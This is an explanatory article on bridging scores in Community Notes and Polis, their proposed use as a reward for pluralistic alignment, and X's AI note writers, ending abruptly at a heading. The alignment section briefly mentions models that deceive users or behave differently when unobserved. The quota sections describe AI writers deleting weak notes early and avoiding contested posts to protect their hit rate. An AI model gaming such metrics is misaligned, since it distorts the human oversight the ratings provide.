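# Bridging algorithms applied to language-model outputs and AI alignment

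## What a bridging score is and how it is computed

A *bridging score* is any number that rises when people who usually disagree with one another approve of the same text. A bridging algorithm ranks texts by this score. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes to decide which ones the public sees. Engineers built bridging algorithms for text written by people, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write some of the text being ranked. Researchers have also proposed training the models on bridging scores.

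The idea answers a problem with the two obvious ways to rank things. One is to count approvals, and then the larger side decides: if four raters in five belong to one camp, that camp can publish nearly anything it likes about the other. The alternative, which most social media feeds use, is to rank by engagement, meaning clicks, reactions, comments and shares. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, argue that this produces a "bias toward division", because inflammatory posts earn attention and people who want attention learn to write them. (How much of the growing dislike between political parties comes from digital media is still in dispute, as they concede.)

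Ovadya and Thorburn define a system as bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, which it can do without changing anyone's policy views. Designers can't observe this effect from a single post, so they need a proxy they can measure. The most obvious proxy is showing people more posts from the other side, but some evidence suggests that this makes relations worse. "Diverse approval", which is what a bridging score measures, has worked better in practice, though Ovadya and Thorburn call the evidence for all the proxies they discuss limited. A high bridging score therefore describes how people rated a post and is only tentative evidence of greater understanding or trust.

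### From Polis to Community Notes

Civic consultation sites used bridging before social media platforms did. YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 federal election, gave each participant a credibility rating that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for consultations on digital policy, lets participants post short comments and vote on each other's. It then sorts the voters into opinion groups and promotes the comments that all the groups accept.

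Twitter (now X) started a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. At first, a note appeared publicly if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful. A one-sided group of raters can meet even that high threshold, and raters tended to favour notes by people on their own political side. Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The Birdwatch team published the method that October in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which remains the main reference for how it works. The term "bridging-based ranking" comes from a white paper that Ovadya wrote the same year, which uses Birdwatch as one of its examples.

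After Birdwatch became Community Notes, other platforms adopted similar systems. Meta now runs a version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads; TikTok has one called Footnotes; and YouTube has tested its own. Truong, Wu and colleagues report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) that Meta and TikTok adopted the same core algorithm as X, but that neither opens its code or data to outsiders. X opens both, so nearly everything researchers know about bridging at scale comes from X.

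### The Community Notes model

X tells its users that a note will appear if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. The computation behind that sentence is a matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to guess what a customer will like. Picture a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Almost all the cells are empty. The model tries to reproduce the filled ones with this formula:

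predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of everybody to rate notes as helpful. Truong and colleagues got about 0.17 when they ran the algorithm on X's full data from June 2025.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u. Some people like most notes.
- f_u is the *rater factor*, a number that places the rater on the main line of disagreement, and f_n places the note on the same line. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.
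- i_n is the *note intercept*, the part of a note's ratings that the raters' viewpoints and leniency leave unexplained. This is the bridging score of Community Notes.

Community Notes fits the whole formula but keeps only the note's intercept, i_n, whereas a recommender would use every term to predict what one person will enjoy. In the published version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 becomes Currently Rated Helpful and everyone can see it. At −0.08 or below, it becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful. Notes in between stay at Needs More Ratings.

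The model infers each rater's factor from the ratings alone, without being given anyone's party or opinions. If two people repeatedly disagree about the same notes, the model fits their ratings best by giving them factors of opposite sign. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes the resulting scale on X as running roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). The scale could have been different, because the model captures whatever division best explains the ratings, and with a single factor per person it captures only one. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor in a small American pilot and found that it barely helped, cutting the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. With only one factor, a note that pleases both left and right would still score well even if it offended a religious minority spread across both.

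### Two notes, a hundred raters

Suppose eighty raters have a factor of +1, twenty have a factor of −1, and all are equally lenient. Everyone in the large camp rates note A helpful. In the small camp, four people rate it helpful and sixteen rate it not helpful, so A averages 1.0 in the large camp and 0.2 in the small one. In each camp, 80% of raters rate note B helpful, so B averages 0.8 in both.

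Over all hundred raters, A averages 0.84 and B averages 0.80. Under Birdwatch's original rule, A just reaches the 84% threshold and becomes public, but B does not.

Without its penalty terms, the model in effect fits a straight line to each note's ratings, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. A's line rises from 0.2 at −1 to 1.0 at +1, so its slope, the note factor, is 0.4, and it passes through 0.6 at a rater factor of zero. B's line is flat at 0.8. When the rater factor is zero, f_u · f_n is also zero, so the predicted rating is μ + i_u + i_n. If μ and the raters' leniency, i_u, add up to 0.3, the note intercepts, i_n, are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so only B passes the 0.40 threshold.

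The sizes of the camps don't affect the result, so ninety-five raters against five would give the same two lines. B beats A whatever the baseline, but with a baseline of 0.2 or less, A would also reach 0.40. A note can therefore be somewhat slanted and still get a good bridging score, provided that the less friendly side likes it well enough.

### What the penalties do

Ratings of real notes are rarely this tidy. Suppose only the +1 camp has rated note C so far, and every rater gave it a 1. Those ratings are 0.7 above the baseline. Under the formula, C may be a good note (i_n = 0.7), or this camp may simply like it (f_n = 0.7). Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, as does any mixture of the two.

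The penalties break the tie. The model minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Explaining a rating by quality (the intercept) is therefore penalised five times as heavily as explaining it by viewpoint (the factor). If the rater factors stay at +1, the smallest total penalty for making up 0.7 comes from an intercept of about 0.12 and a note factor of about 0.58, so C stays unpublished. With equal penalties, each would be 0.35. If raters from the −1 camp then also give C a 1, its intercept rises, because the viewpoint explanation would have predicted low ratings from them. Wojcik and colleagues penalised intercepts more heavily because they thought that showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

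The penalty that pulls an intercept towards zero has the most effect on notes with few ratings. As Li and Bakker explain, the penalty is the same however many ratings a note has, while the influence of the data grows with each rating. With everything else fixed, a penalty that weighs as much as k ratings shrinks the raw intercept by the factor n/(n + k) after n ratings. If k is 3, a value chosen only for illustration, Note B's raw intercept of 0.5 becomes 0.31 after five ratings, 0.40 after twelve and 0.49 after a hundred. A low score can therefore mean that people disliked the note, that the two sides split over it, or only that the note is new. This matters for the AI note writers, automated accounts that propose notes, because their notes often arrive after the human ones.

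### Who counts as a rater, and what has changed since

The 2022 pipeline first drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It then fits the model and assigns each note a provisional status. Next, it removes raters whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, along with raters who had written poorly received notes. In the pilot data, this second round of filtering removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The pipeline then fits the model again on the remaining data.

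The filter is somewhat circular because it judges raters by an outcome that the same raters produced. Truong and colleagues ran the real code on simulated ratings to see when it breaks. The filter caught saboteurs who voted down good notes as long as the saboteurs were rare. Once they made up about 12% of the raters and did this consistently, they shifted the consensus against which the filter judges raters, and it stopped removing them. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

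X has kept changing the system, so the 2022 thresholds are best read as the core of the rule rather than all of it. The June 2025 code that Truong and colleagues used still required an intercept above 0.4, but it also required the note factor's absolute value to be below 0.5, so a strongly slanted note now fails whatever its intercept. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, mentions another scoring method, which X announced as a pilot in November 2025 after complaints that notes appear too slowly.

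One test of whether the switch from majority to bridging worked as intended is a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, in which Wojcik and colleagues compared notes selected by different algorithms. Democrats found the notes chosen by matrix factorisation about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the baselines, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. As one would hope, the gain was larger among Republicans, the smaller group in the sample, but the comparison covered only 38 notes.

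Bertani and colleagues compared raters' behavior before and after the new rule. Raters split less cleanly into two opposed blocs afterward (their measure of the split fell from 0.74 to 0.65), even though the share of negative relations between raters and note authors rose from 32% to 39%. The number of raters doubled over the same months, so not all of the change can be attributed to the rule, but the pattern held among people who rated in both periods. Outside judges somewhat preferred the later notes, though the difference could be due to chance.

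However, bridging left more notes undecided than the majority rule had. Truong and colleagues cite a count in which only 8.3% of all notes submitted up to January 2025 became public, after an average delay of 26 hours. Their simulations suggest that much of this comes from sparse ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed about 1% of the notes that deserved publication. It missed at least 30% when ratings were as sparse as X's real ones and note quality varied more.

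### The Polis score

Polis computes the same kind of score differently. It records each participant's votes as a row of numbers, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then reduces these rows to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It groups participants in this two-dimensional space using k-means clustering, which places k centres and assigns each person to the nearest. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people best.

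Then, for every comment, it computes what it calls group-informed consensus:

score = the product, over all groups g, of (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

A_g is the number of people in group g who agreed with the comment, and V_g is the number who voted on it. Each fraction is roughly the group's rate of agreement. The added 1 and 2 keep groups with few votes from producing extreme values. A group with no votes counts as one half, and a group with two votes, both in favour, counts as three quarters. Here too, it is hard for a new comment to rank at the top.

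Because the formula multiplies across groups, one group's strong disagreement is enough to give a comment a low score. If we treat the camps from the earlier example as groups and a helpful rating as agreement, note A scores 81/82 × 5/22, or 0.22, and note B scores 65/82 × 17/22, or 0.61. The size of each camp again hardly matters.

The two scores define a side differently. Polis divides participants into groups, and its score depends on how it divides them. A comment with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.51 if there are three, so scores from different consultations aren't comparable. A minority too small to form its own cluster is absorbed into a larger one. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), group-based rankings give guarantees only to groups specified beforehand, while the criterion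 proposed in the paper gives them to every subset of voters. Community Notes places raters on a continuous line, which Wojcik and colleagues consider an advantage because it requires no clusters. However, Polis's score is easier to explain to participants, and it can handle three or more camps, which a single line does badly.

### Preference training and alignment

Both scores were designed to choose among existing texts. Such a score could also shape the texts that a language model writes, because developers already train these models on human judgments. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. From those choices they train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a number r. In the standard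 version, the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), so a larger gap means a more lopsided preference. Finally, they gradually adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers from the reward model, usually with some penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li, De and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that the choices often come from a small group of paid labellers. The reward model pools these choices, which again favours the larger camp. If the eighty raters of the large camp prefer A and the twenty others prefer B, the best-fitting reward puts A ahead by about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 80/20), and the language model learns to write more like A.

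AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to act as the people it serves intend and in keeping with their values. This definition assumes that those people want the same thing. *Pluralistic alignment* is the harder problem of serving people whose values differ without training the model on one averaged preference. A bridging score is one candidate for the reward in that setting, because a text can't earn a high score by pleasing only the larger camp. It addresses only part of alignment, since ratings of a model's finished texts can't establish whether the model deceives its users or behaves differently when it expects no one to check.

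### Averages, compromises, neutrality and truth

Approval across a divide differs from average approval because an average lets enthusiasm on one side offset dislike on the other, as notes A and B show.

A bridging score depends on whether people on opposing sides approve of a text, whereas a compromise is defined by its position between theirs. If one party wants a tax of 10% and the other wants 20%, then 15% is the compromise, but both may loathe it, in which case it would get a low bridging score. A text can also score well without being a compromise. For example, people on both sides can find a note useful if it points out that a photograph of a riot was taken in 2011 in a different country.

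Neutrality is closer to bridging, because a neutral note and a bridging note will often both have a factor near zero. But the factor measures slant, while the intercept separately measures approval. When Wojcik and colleagues plotted the pilot notes, those with the highest and lowest intercepts both tended to have factors close to zero. A badly written note with no sources is neutral in this sense, since everyone dislikes it. A note can also flatly contradict a politician and still bridge, if the politician's own supporters accept the correction. Some content pleases everyone because it has no substance, and Ovadya and Thorburn worry that diverse approval, applied to a whole feed, would reward cat memes.

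The formula has no term for truth, the quality that matters most for fact-checking. Wojcik and colleagues warn that notes carry no guarantee of accuracy, and that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. To test the notes' influence, they surveyed Twitter users again in April 2022 and found that people who saw a note the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the claim in the post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that the notes persuade people in both parties, but weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because a convincing false note would also lower agreement.

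The hope is that people who disagree about politics make different mistakes, so a statement that both sides approve is more likely to be sound. This is reasonable when the errors are partisan. But a mistake that both camps share will score as well as a fact, and a true statement won't pass if one camp refuses to accept it. Wojcik and colleagues recognized the second problem and thought that, in an extreme case, the system might produce good notes only on trivial subjects. They reported that in practice it was still producing good notes on contentious political and health topics.

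## How X lets language models write notes that people rate

Since 2025, X has let language models propose notes alongside people. Volunteers need time to research a good note, which limits how many notes there are to rate. Language models can search the web, compare sources and draft a correction within minutes.

Li and colleagues argued for this arrangement in a position paper. They propose that people and models contribute notes to a single pool, which only people may rate. The bridging algorithm then treats all notes the same way, whether a person or a model wrote them. They argue that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, and that who writes them matters much less. If they are right, a platform can let models write many of its notes without losing legitimacy, as long as a varied group of people still rates them. The paper does not test whether readers trust a note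 less when they know a model wrote it. Three of its nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

Li and colleagues want people to keep writing notes alongside models. They expect people to do better on breaking news, niche subjects, and posts where a writer must understand the audience to see why a note would help. They also worry that too many machine-written notes would overwhelm the raters, and that human writers would lose interest once models produce notes in large numbers.

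X announced AI note writers on 1 July 2025 and promised that their notes would appear "if found helpful by people from different perspectives" (quoted in Social Media Today). Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI writers can't rate notes. X admitted the first AI writers on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of the system. All its authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok models. Most of the paper's figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026, when the team froze its code to measure a stable system.

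### Fifty test notes

The interface lets a developer's program fetch posts that may need a note, get a draft scored, submit a note, delete it, and read its ratings and status. The developer's X account must have a verified email address and phone number and must not already be a Community Notes contributor. According to X's developer guide, a note can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source. The writer must also classify the post as misleading or not.

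Before raters see any of its notes, a new writer has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent test notes. At least 95% of the notes must have links that load, so at most two may have dead links. At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, so at most one may fail. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X fine-tuned on old notes to predict the tags and statuses they received. It estimates whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

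X compares the new writer's ClaimOpinion scores with those of notes that people rated helpful. At least 30% of the new notes must score above the 20th percentile of the helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. This is a low bar, because a writer whose scores had the same distribution as the helpful notes would have 80% of its notes above the 20th percentile and only 5% below the 5th.

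The checks encourage developers to produce notes that link to working pages, stay civil and stick to the post's claim. They do much less to encourage accuracy, because a working page may not support the note, and ClaimOpinion predicts raters' reactions without checking the facts.

Only 5 of the 65 accounts that started the process failed, all on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted the 50 test notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 went on to publish notes for rating. The main constraint on AI writers therefore comes after admission, when people's ratings start to determine how much each account may write.

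In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young claims that his team of independent developers produced the first public AI note. He reports that readers saw the team's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

### The quota

An AI writer's daily quota depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all notes counted. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. The quota rises linearly between those points.

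X calculates the hit rate over the writer's last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses whichever is higher. X leaves undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings out of the 14-day figure to avoid penalizing writers for writing notes on posts that few people see.

Suppose a writer has 100 counted notes, of which 14 are helpful, 4 are not helpful and 82 are undecided. Its hit rate is 10%, and it may submit 50 notes a day. If it had predicted that 50 of the undecided notes would stay undecided and held them back, it would have had a hit rate of 20% and a quota of 500 notes a day without writing any better notes. This gives developers a strong reason to predict what raters will do and submit only the notes likely to be rated helpful. The quota stops rising above a hit rate of 20%, so a very successful writer can try harder posts until its hit rate falls back to that level.

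A note that raters on the left and right disagree about usually stays undecided. Once counted, it lowers the writer's hit rate because it adds to the total but not to the successes, though it does so by less than a note rated not helpful. This gives writers a reason to avoid contested subjects.

Several other limits respond faster than the hit rate. A writer with fewer than 20 notes may submit 10 a day. The limit drops to five a day if at least three of the writer's last five decided notes were not helpful, and to two if eight of its last ten were not helpful. Otherwise, to prevent a sudden surge, its daily limit can't exceed five notes or five times its average daily output over the past month, whichever is greater.

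Human writers would have a hit rate of 1.4% under this formula. Among their notes with a status or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful, and subtracting the 9.0% rated not helpful leaves 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate would be allowed five notes a day, the minimum.

### The four feeds

People can write a note on any post, but an AI writer gets its candidate posts from four feeds. X fills these feeds according to how strongly users have signalled that a post may be misleading. Users can signal this explicitly, by pressing a button to request a note, or indirectly, such as by asking Grok, X's chatbot, in a reply whether the post is true. Requests count for more if the same user's earlier requests led to helpful notes.

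| Feed | What a post needs | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Posts with a helpful human note that the feed contained | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% | Every admitted writer |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% | Writers with 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and at most 10% rated not helpful |
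| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% | Same as Large |
| XXL | One indirect signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% | Same as Large, plus at least 100 more helpful than not helpful notes over 90 days |

A post usually enters the XXL feed first and moves into the smaller ones as requests accumulate. The Small feed is the easiest place to find posts that deserve a note, but half of its posts are more than ten hours old, and many readers have already seen them by then. In the XXL feed, one post in ten arrives within nine minutes of publication. Writers have a reason to build a good record on the Small feed because it earns them access to fresher posts.

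The separate limit on notes rated not helpful prevents writers from qualifying for the larger feeds by writing recklessly and offsetting many not helpful notes with slightly more helpful ones. For example, a writer with 6 helpful notes and 1 not helpful note out of 100 can use the larger feeds, but a writer with 20 helpful and 15 not helpful can't, even though both have a hit rate of 5%.

### One post in the Community Writer

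The *Community Writer*, X's own AI note writer, is the largest user of the interface. X has published the writer's code, so outsiders can see what it does at each stage.

For example, a post might show a photograph of a flooded airport with the caption "Miami this morning", when the photograph is six years old and from another city. If a reader replies by asking Grok whether the post is true, the post goes into the XXL feed.

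The Notable Post Model, a small neural network, then estimates whether the post will end up with a helpful note from any writer. It uses the post's likes, replies and views, the author's followers and record of earlier notes, and the post's age, language and text. It tends to filter out posts that few people see, because notes on them would never collect enough ratings. In June the model passed 17% of the posts in the XXL feed and 54% of those in the XL feed, and it was not applied to the Small feed. Filtering reduced the XXL feed's share of the posts on which a human-written note became public from 73% to 56%.

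If the airport post passes, it joins a queue that serves the newest posts first and gives priority to smaller feeds and higher predictions. Two models then research it separately. Grok 4.20, a general model, gets long instructions about when a correction is worth making and how to phrase it. CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data, gets a short prompt and the sources that users suggested most often when they requested a note. Both models can search the web and X and examine images, and either can skip the note if the post needs no context or it finds no adequate source. Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each.

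Three further models, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors, try to stop drafts that would fail:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is a Grok model with special training to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. It is more lenient when more users have asked for one.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures, and blocks it if it repeats a recognisable mistake.
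- The Screenshot Rejector looks at images of the post and of the linked pages. For the airport post, the source would have to contain the very same photograph, since a picture of some other flood wouldn't establish where this one was taken.

If drafts from both writing models survive, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. For a random 10% of posts, it may also submit the other draft.

Of every 1,000 posts in the XXL feed, about 171 pass the Notable Post Model, 112 get a draft and 13 get a note that raters can see. One or two of the 1,000 get a public note from the Community Writer.

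Raters see the airport note with a line of purple text that identifies it as AI-generated, and the ordinary scoring algorithm applies to it. The Community Writer fetches the note's ratings every minute and feeds them to its Deletion Model, which estimates the note's chance of being rated helpful overall. The model counts helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, so it can distinguish a note that one camp dislikes from one that both dislike. It also uses the tags that raters attach, such as "insufficient sourcing". Once a note has five ratings, the Deletion Model withdraws it if its estimated chance falls below a set threshold. With three or four ratings, the model withdraws the note only when it is highly confident.

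The scoring algorithm generally needs at least five ratings to classify a note as not helpful and ten to classify it as helpful. The Deletion Model can therefore remove a note before the official process can classify it.

Withdrawing a note saves raters work and protects the writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the writer's total, but it can no longer count as not helpful, which would lower the hit rate of a writer with 100 counted notes by another percentage point. Only writers whose helpful notes outnumber their not helpful ones by at least 100 over 90 days can see their ratings live, so newcomers can't use this method.

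The Community Writer may draft a new version of the airport note if the note is still undecided after one hour, and again if it is still undecided after three. A fourth rejector blocks the new version unless it differs in substance, for example by adding a better source. If the writer first processed a post within 45 minutes of its publication, it also makes another attempt later, when users may have added requests and suggestions.

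### Judgments and predictions of judgments

People influence nearly every stage of this process, though mostly in advance. Their requests fill the feeds, their suggested sources go into the prompt, and their ratings of older notes train the models. But nobody judges the airport note until after it is submitted. By then, four models (the Notable Post Model, ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector and the Recent Context Rejector) have estimated how people would receive a note on that post.

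Raters can correct these predictions only when they are too favorable, because a poor note then reaches the raters and they reject it. When a prediction is too unfavorable, a good draft is discarded and no rating reveals the mistake. The Notable Post Model's mistakes can be partly checked because people can still write notes on the posts it discards, and Miller and colleagues tested it against notes from other writers. A rejected draft can't be tested this way unless someone else proposes much the same note. Deleting a note causes a similar problem because it stops the ratings.

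More AI-written notes could weaken even the partial safeguard. X trains the Notable Post Model on whether past posts received a helpful note from any source. As the Community Writer supplies more of those notes, a post it skips is more likely to have no helpful note, in which case the training data will mark the skip as correct.

### Collaborative Notes

Raters can accept or refuse the Community Writer's notes, but they can't ask for specific changes. On 5 February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, a format that allows this. Grok writes the draft, as Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reported. At launch, only contributors with a strong record could request a Collaborative Note, and only on English-language posts, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026).

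*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) describes what happens after someone requests a note. The system collects the post, its replies, any images or video and any existing notes, and Grok drafts a note. Automatic checks reject drafts that contain spam, read oddly or get a low accuracy estimate from a language model, and the system tries up to ten times. Contributors then rate the note in the usual way and can also write suggestions.

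To decide whether to revise the note, the system next checks whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions are worth including, and whether a new version would be meaningfully different. It readily replaces a note that raters found not helpful, but it changes one they found helpful only if the note turns out to be inaccurate or there is another very strong reason. People who made suggestions are told whether the system used them and why. After two weeks without changes, the note's status locks.

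De and colleagues collected every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% argued about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. About 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editing suggestions made it into the next version, compared with 1% of value judgments and 4% of objections to the use of AI. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.5 sorted the suggestions and Grok judged which ones the revisions had used. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since Grok can replace a weak source when a rater asks but can't reword a note to satisfy a rater who doesn't want AI to write notes.

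Contributors therefore have more influence over the text than they do with the Community Writer, but a model decides which of their suggestions to adopt. Each revision counts as a new note, so earlier ratings don't carry over, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. The people who approve the final version may be mostly different from those who asked for the changes. De and colleagues suggest counting earlier ratings towards later versions, using people who rated both to estimate how opinion has shifted.

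Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that X might extend this kind of feedback to outside AI writers if it works well.

### Whether people still decide

Models can choose the posts, write the notes and withdraw the weak ones, which raises the question of how much people still decide. X says the interface changed how notes are written but not how they are selected for display. A model's note stays hidden until enough people with differing views rate it helpful, however good the model's predictions are.

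Raters have blocked AI notes that contained mistakes, including two found by Columbia Journalism Review. One claimed that an incident in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, and the other called him a private citizen while he was in office. Raters can also block correct notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta counted about fifty notes written to correct it, none of which won enough agreement to appear.

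But the raters' veto over publication gives them no say over drafts they never see. They are like a hiring panel that interviews 13 people a recruiter picked from 1,000 applicants. The panel can reject all 13, but it can't hire anyone the recruiter left out.

Unlike the panel, Community Notes contributors can propose notes of their own, and they still do. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI-written proposal. As long as enough people keep writing notes, a post that a model overlooks can still get one.

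It is unclear how long people will keep writing notes. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, only AI writers had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. They may be right, but the figure would be the same if volunteers had given up competing with a faster writer or had never noticed the post.

X also argues that the community guides the models, since its requests and past ratings shape what they do. This gives the community less control than a vote would. A model that has learned from old ratings will favour what earlier raters liked, and it will adjust to a change of opinion only if notes that test the new opinion still reach raters. X's engineers, rather than the raters, also set the rules, including the 20% hit rate that earns the full quota and the three ratings after which a note can disappear.

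Models may also come to play a part in rating, the last stage reserved for people. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistance, for instance by having one model argue against a note while another defends it, so that raters can judge the arguments without researching the claim from scratch. They concede that the assistants could make the same errors as the AI writers, and a rater who relied on them would then be a poor check on the note.

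### Who runs the writers

Community Notes contributors appear under pseudonyms made from bird names, so outsiders took some time to work out who ran the AI accounts. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported in November that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. In May 2026 Indicator, the publication he writes for, counted eight AI accounts that wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, and described their operators as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Coleman replied that the growing number of AI notes on X showed that people valued them.

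Miller and colleagues, however, report that the Community Writer, which X's own staff run, produced 52% of the notes that became public in June. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours and has built an AI note writer, wrote in October 2026 that X runs all six of the AI writers that dominate the programme. Since Indicator's count and X's figures are only weeks apart, several of the eight accounts probably belonged to X.

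The Community Writer openly uses more than one account. X says it needs to do this to try out new features without disturbing the main system. The writer submitted about 40,000 notes on posts in the 28 days, or roughly 1,430 a day. Each account can submit at most 500 a day, so this takes at least three accounts. Because the quota applies to each account, it doesn't limit how much one operator can write.

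X says that its own writer gets no special treatment. It runs outside the company's internal systems, uses the same public interface as everyone else, and must pass the same checks and earn the same quotas. Outsiders can check much of this in X's public data and code, and anyone who suspects that the scoring favours X's notes can rerun it.

Still, X now writes the rules for AI writers, fills the feeds, runs the scoring and supplies about half of the notes that the public sees. The team that evaluated the Community Writer also built it. X forbids outside developers to use its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Grok), but it has specially trained CN Grok on Community Notes data.

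None of this directly contradicts Li and colleagues' principle, which allows anyone to write notes, including the platform. But they also wanted to keep Community Notes from becoming another form of top-down fact-checking, and that risk grows when the platform's own models draft so many of the notes. Raters can reject Grok's notes, but if Grok consistently misses some kind of false claim, only the remaining writers can give raters a correction to consider.

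## How AI-written notes fare with human raters

People who rate notes on X tend to like AI-written notes about as well as human-written ones, and often slightly better. The two main studies seem to disagree on whether AI notes are more likely to become public. In one, 13% of AI notes and 18% of human notes became public. In the other, 18% of AI notes and 9% of human notes did. The results differ mostly because the studies drew their human notes from very different sets of posts.

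### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker at MIT built an AI note writer and ran it on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence from the web and from X. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then decided whether each post needed a note and wrote one if it did. It wrote no note for about 36% of the posts, usually because it classified them as not misleading. The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

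Li and Bakker tested their own system, and both had joined X staff in writing the position paper that argued for AI note writers. But they published their code and prompts, and X's rating data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

In their main analysis, Li and Bakker estimate how much higher AI-written notes are rated than human-written ones, after adjusting for some raters being more generous than others. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically central raters gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters. The 0.10 advantage barely changed, to 0.096, when Li and Bakker kept only the posts that had both kinds of note, but it fell to 0.066 when the model adjusted for differences between posts instead of differences between notes.

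A simpler test compares the ratings that the same person gave to an AI note and a human note on the same post. There were 21,978 such comparisons, from 10,345 raters. The two notes got the same rating in 71.0% of them, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. When the ratings differed, the AI note was rated higher 54.4% of the time. With this many comparisons, that lead is too large to be chance.

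Li and Bakker also tested whether the preference carries over to the note intercept, which decides publication. For each post, they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on it, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, and ran X's scoring algorithm on them. The AI notes had an average intercept of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have become public on these ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages are low because each note had only about eight ratings left, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

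One result in Li and Bakker's supplement is less favourable to the AI writer. They paired each AI note with each human note on the same post and compared the intercepts the notes had earned on X. The AI note had the higher intercept in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs, but that figure counts a post with six human notes six times. When every post counted once, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time, with a margin of error that just reaches 50%. The AI writer did best on posts with many human notes and no better than people on the typical post. However, the AI notes had usually arrived late and collected fewer ratings.

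### Seven months of public data

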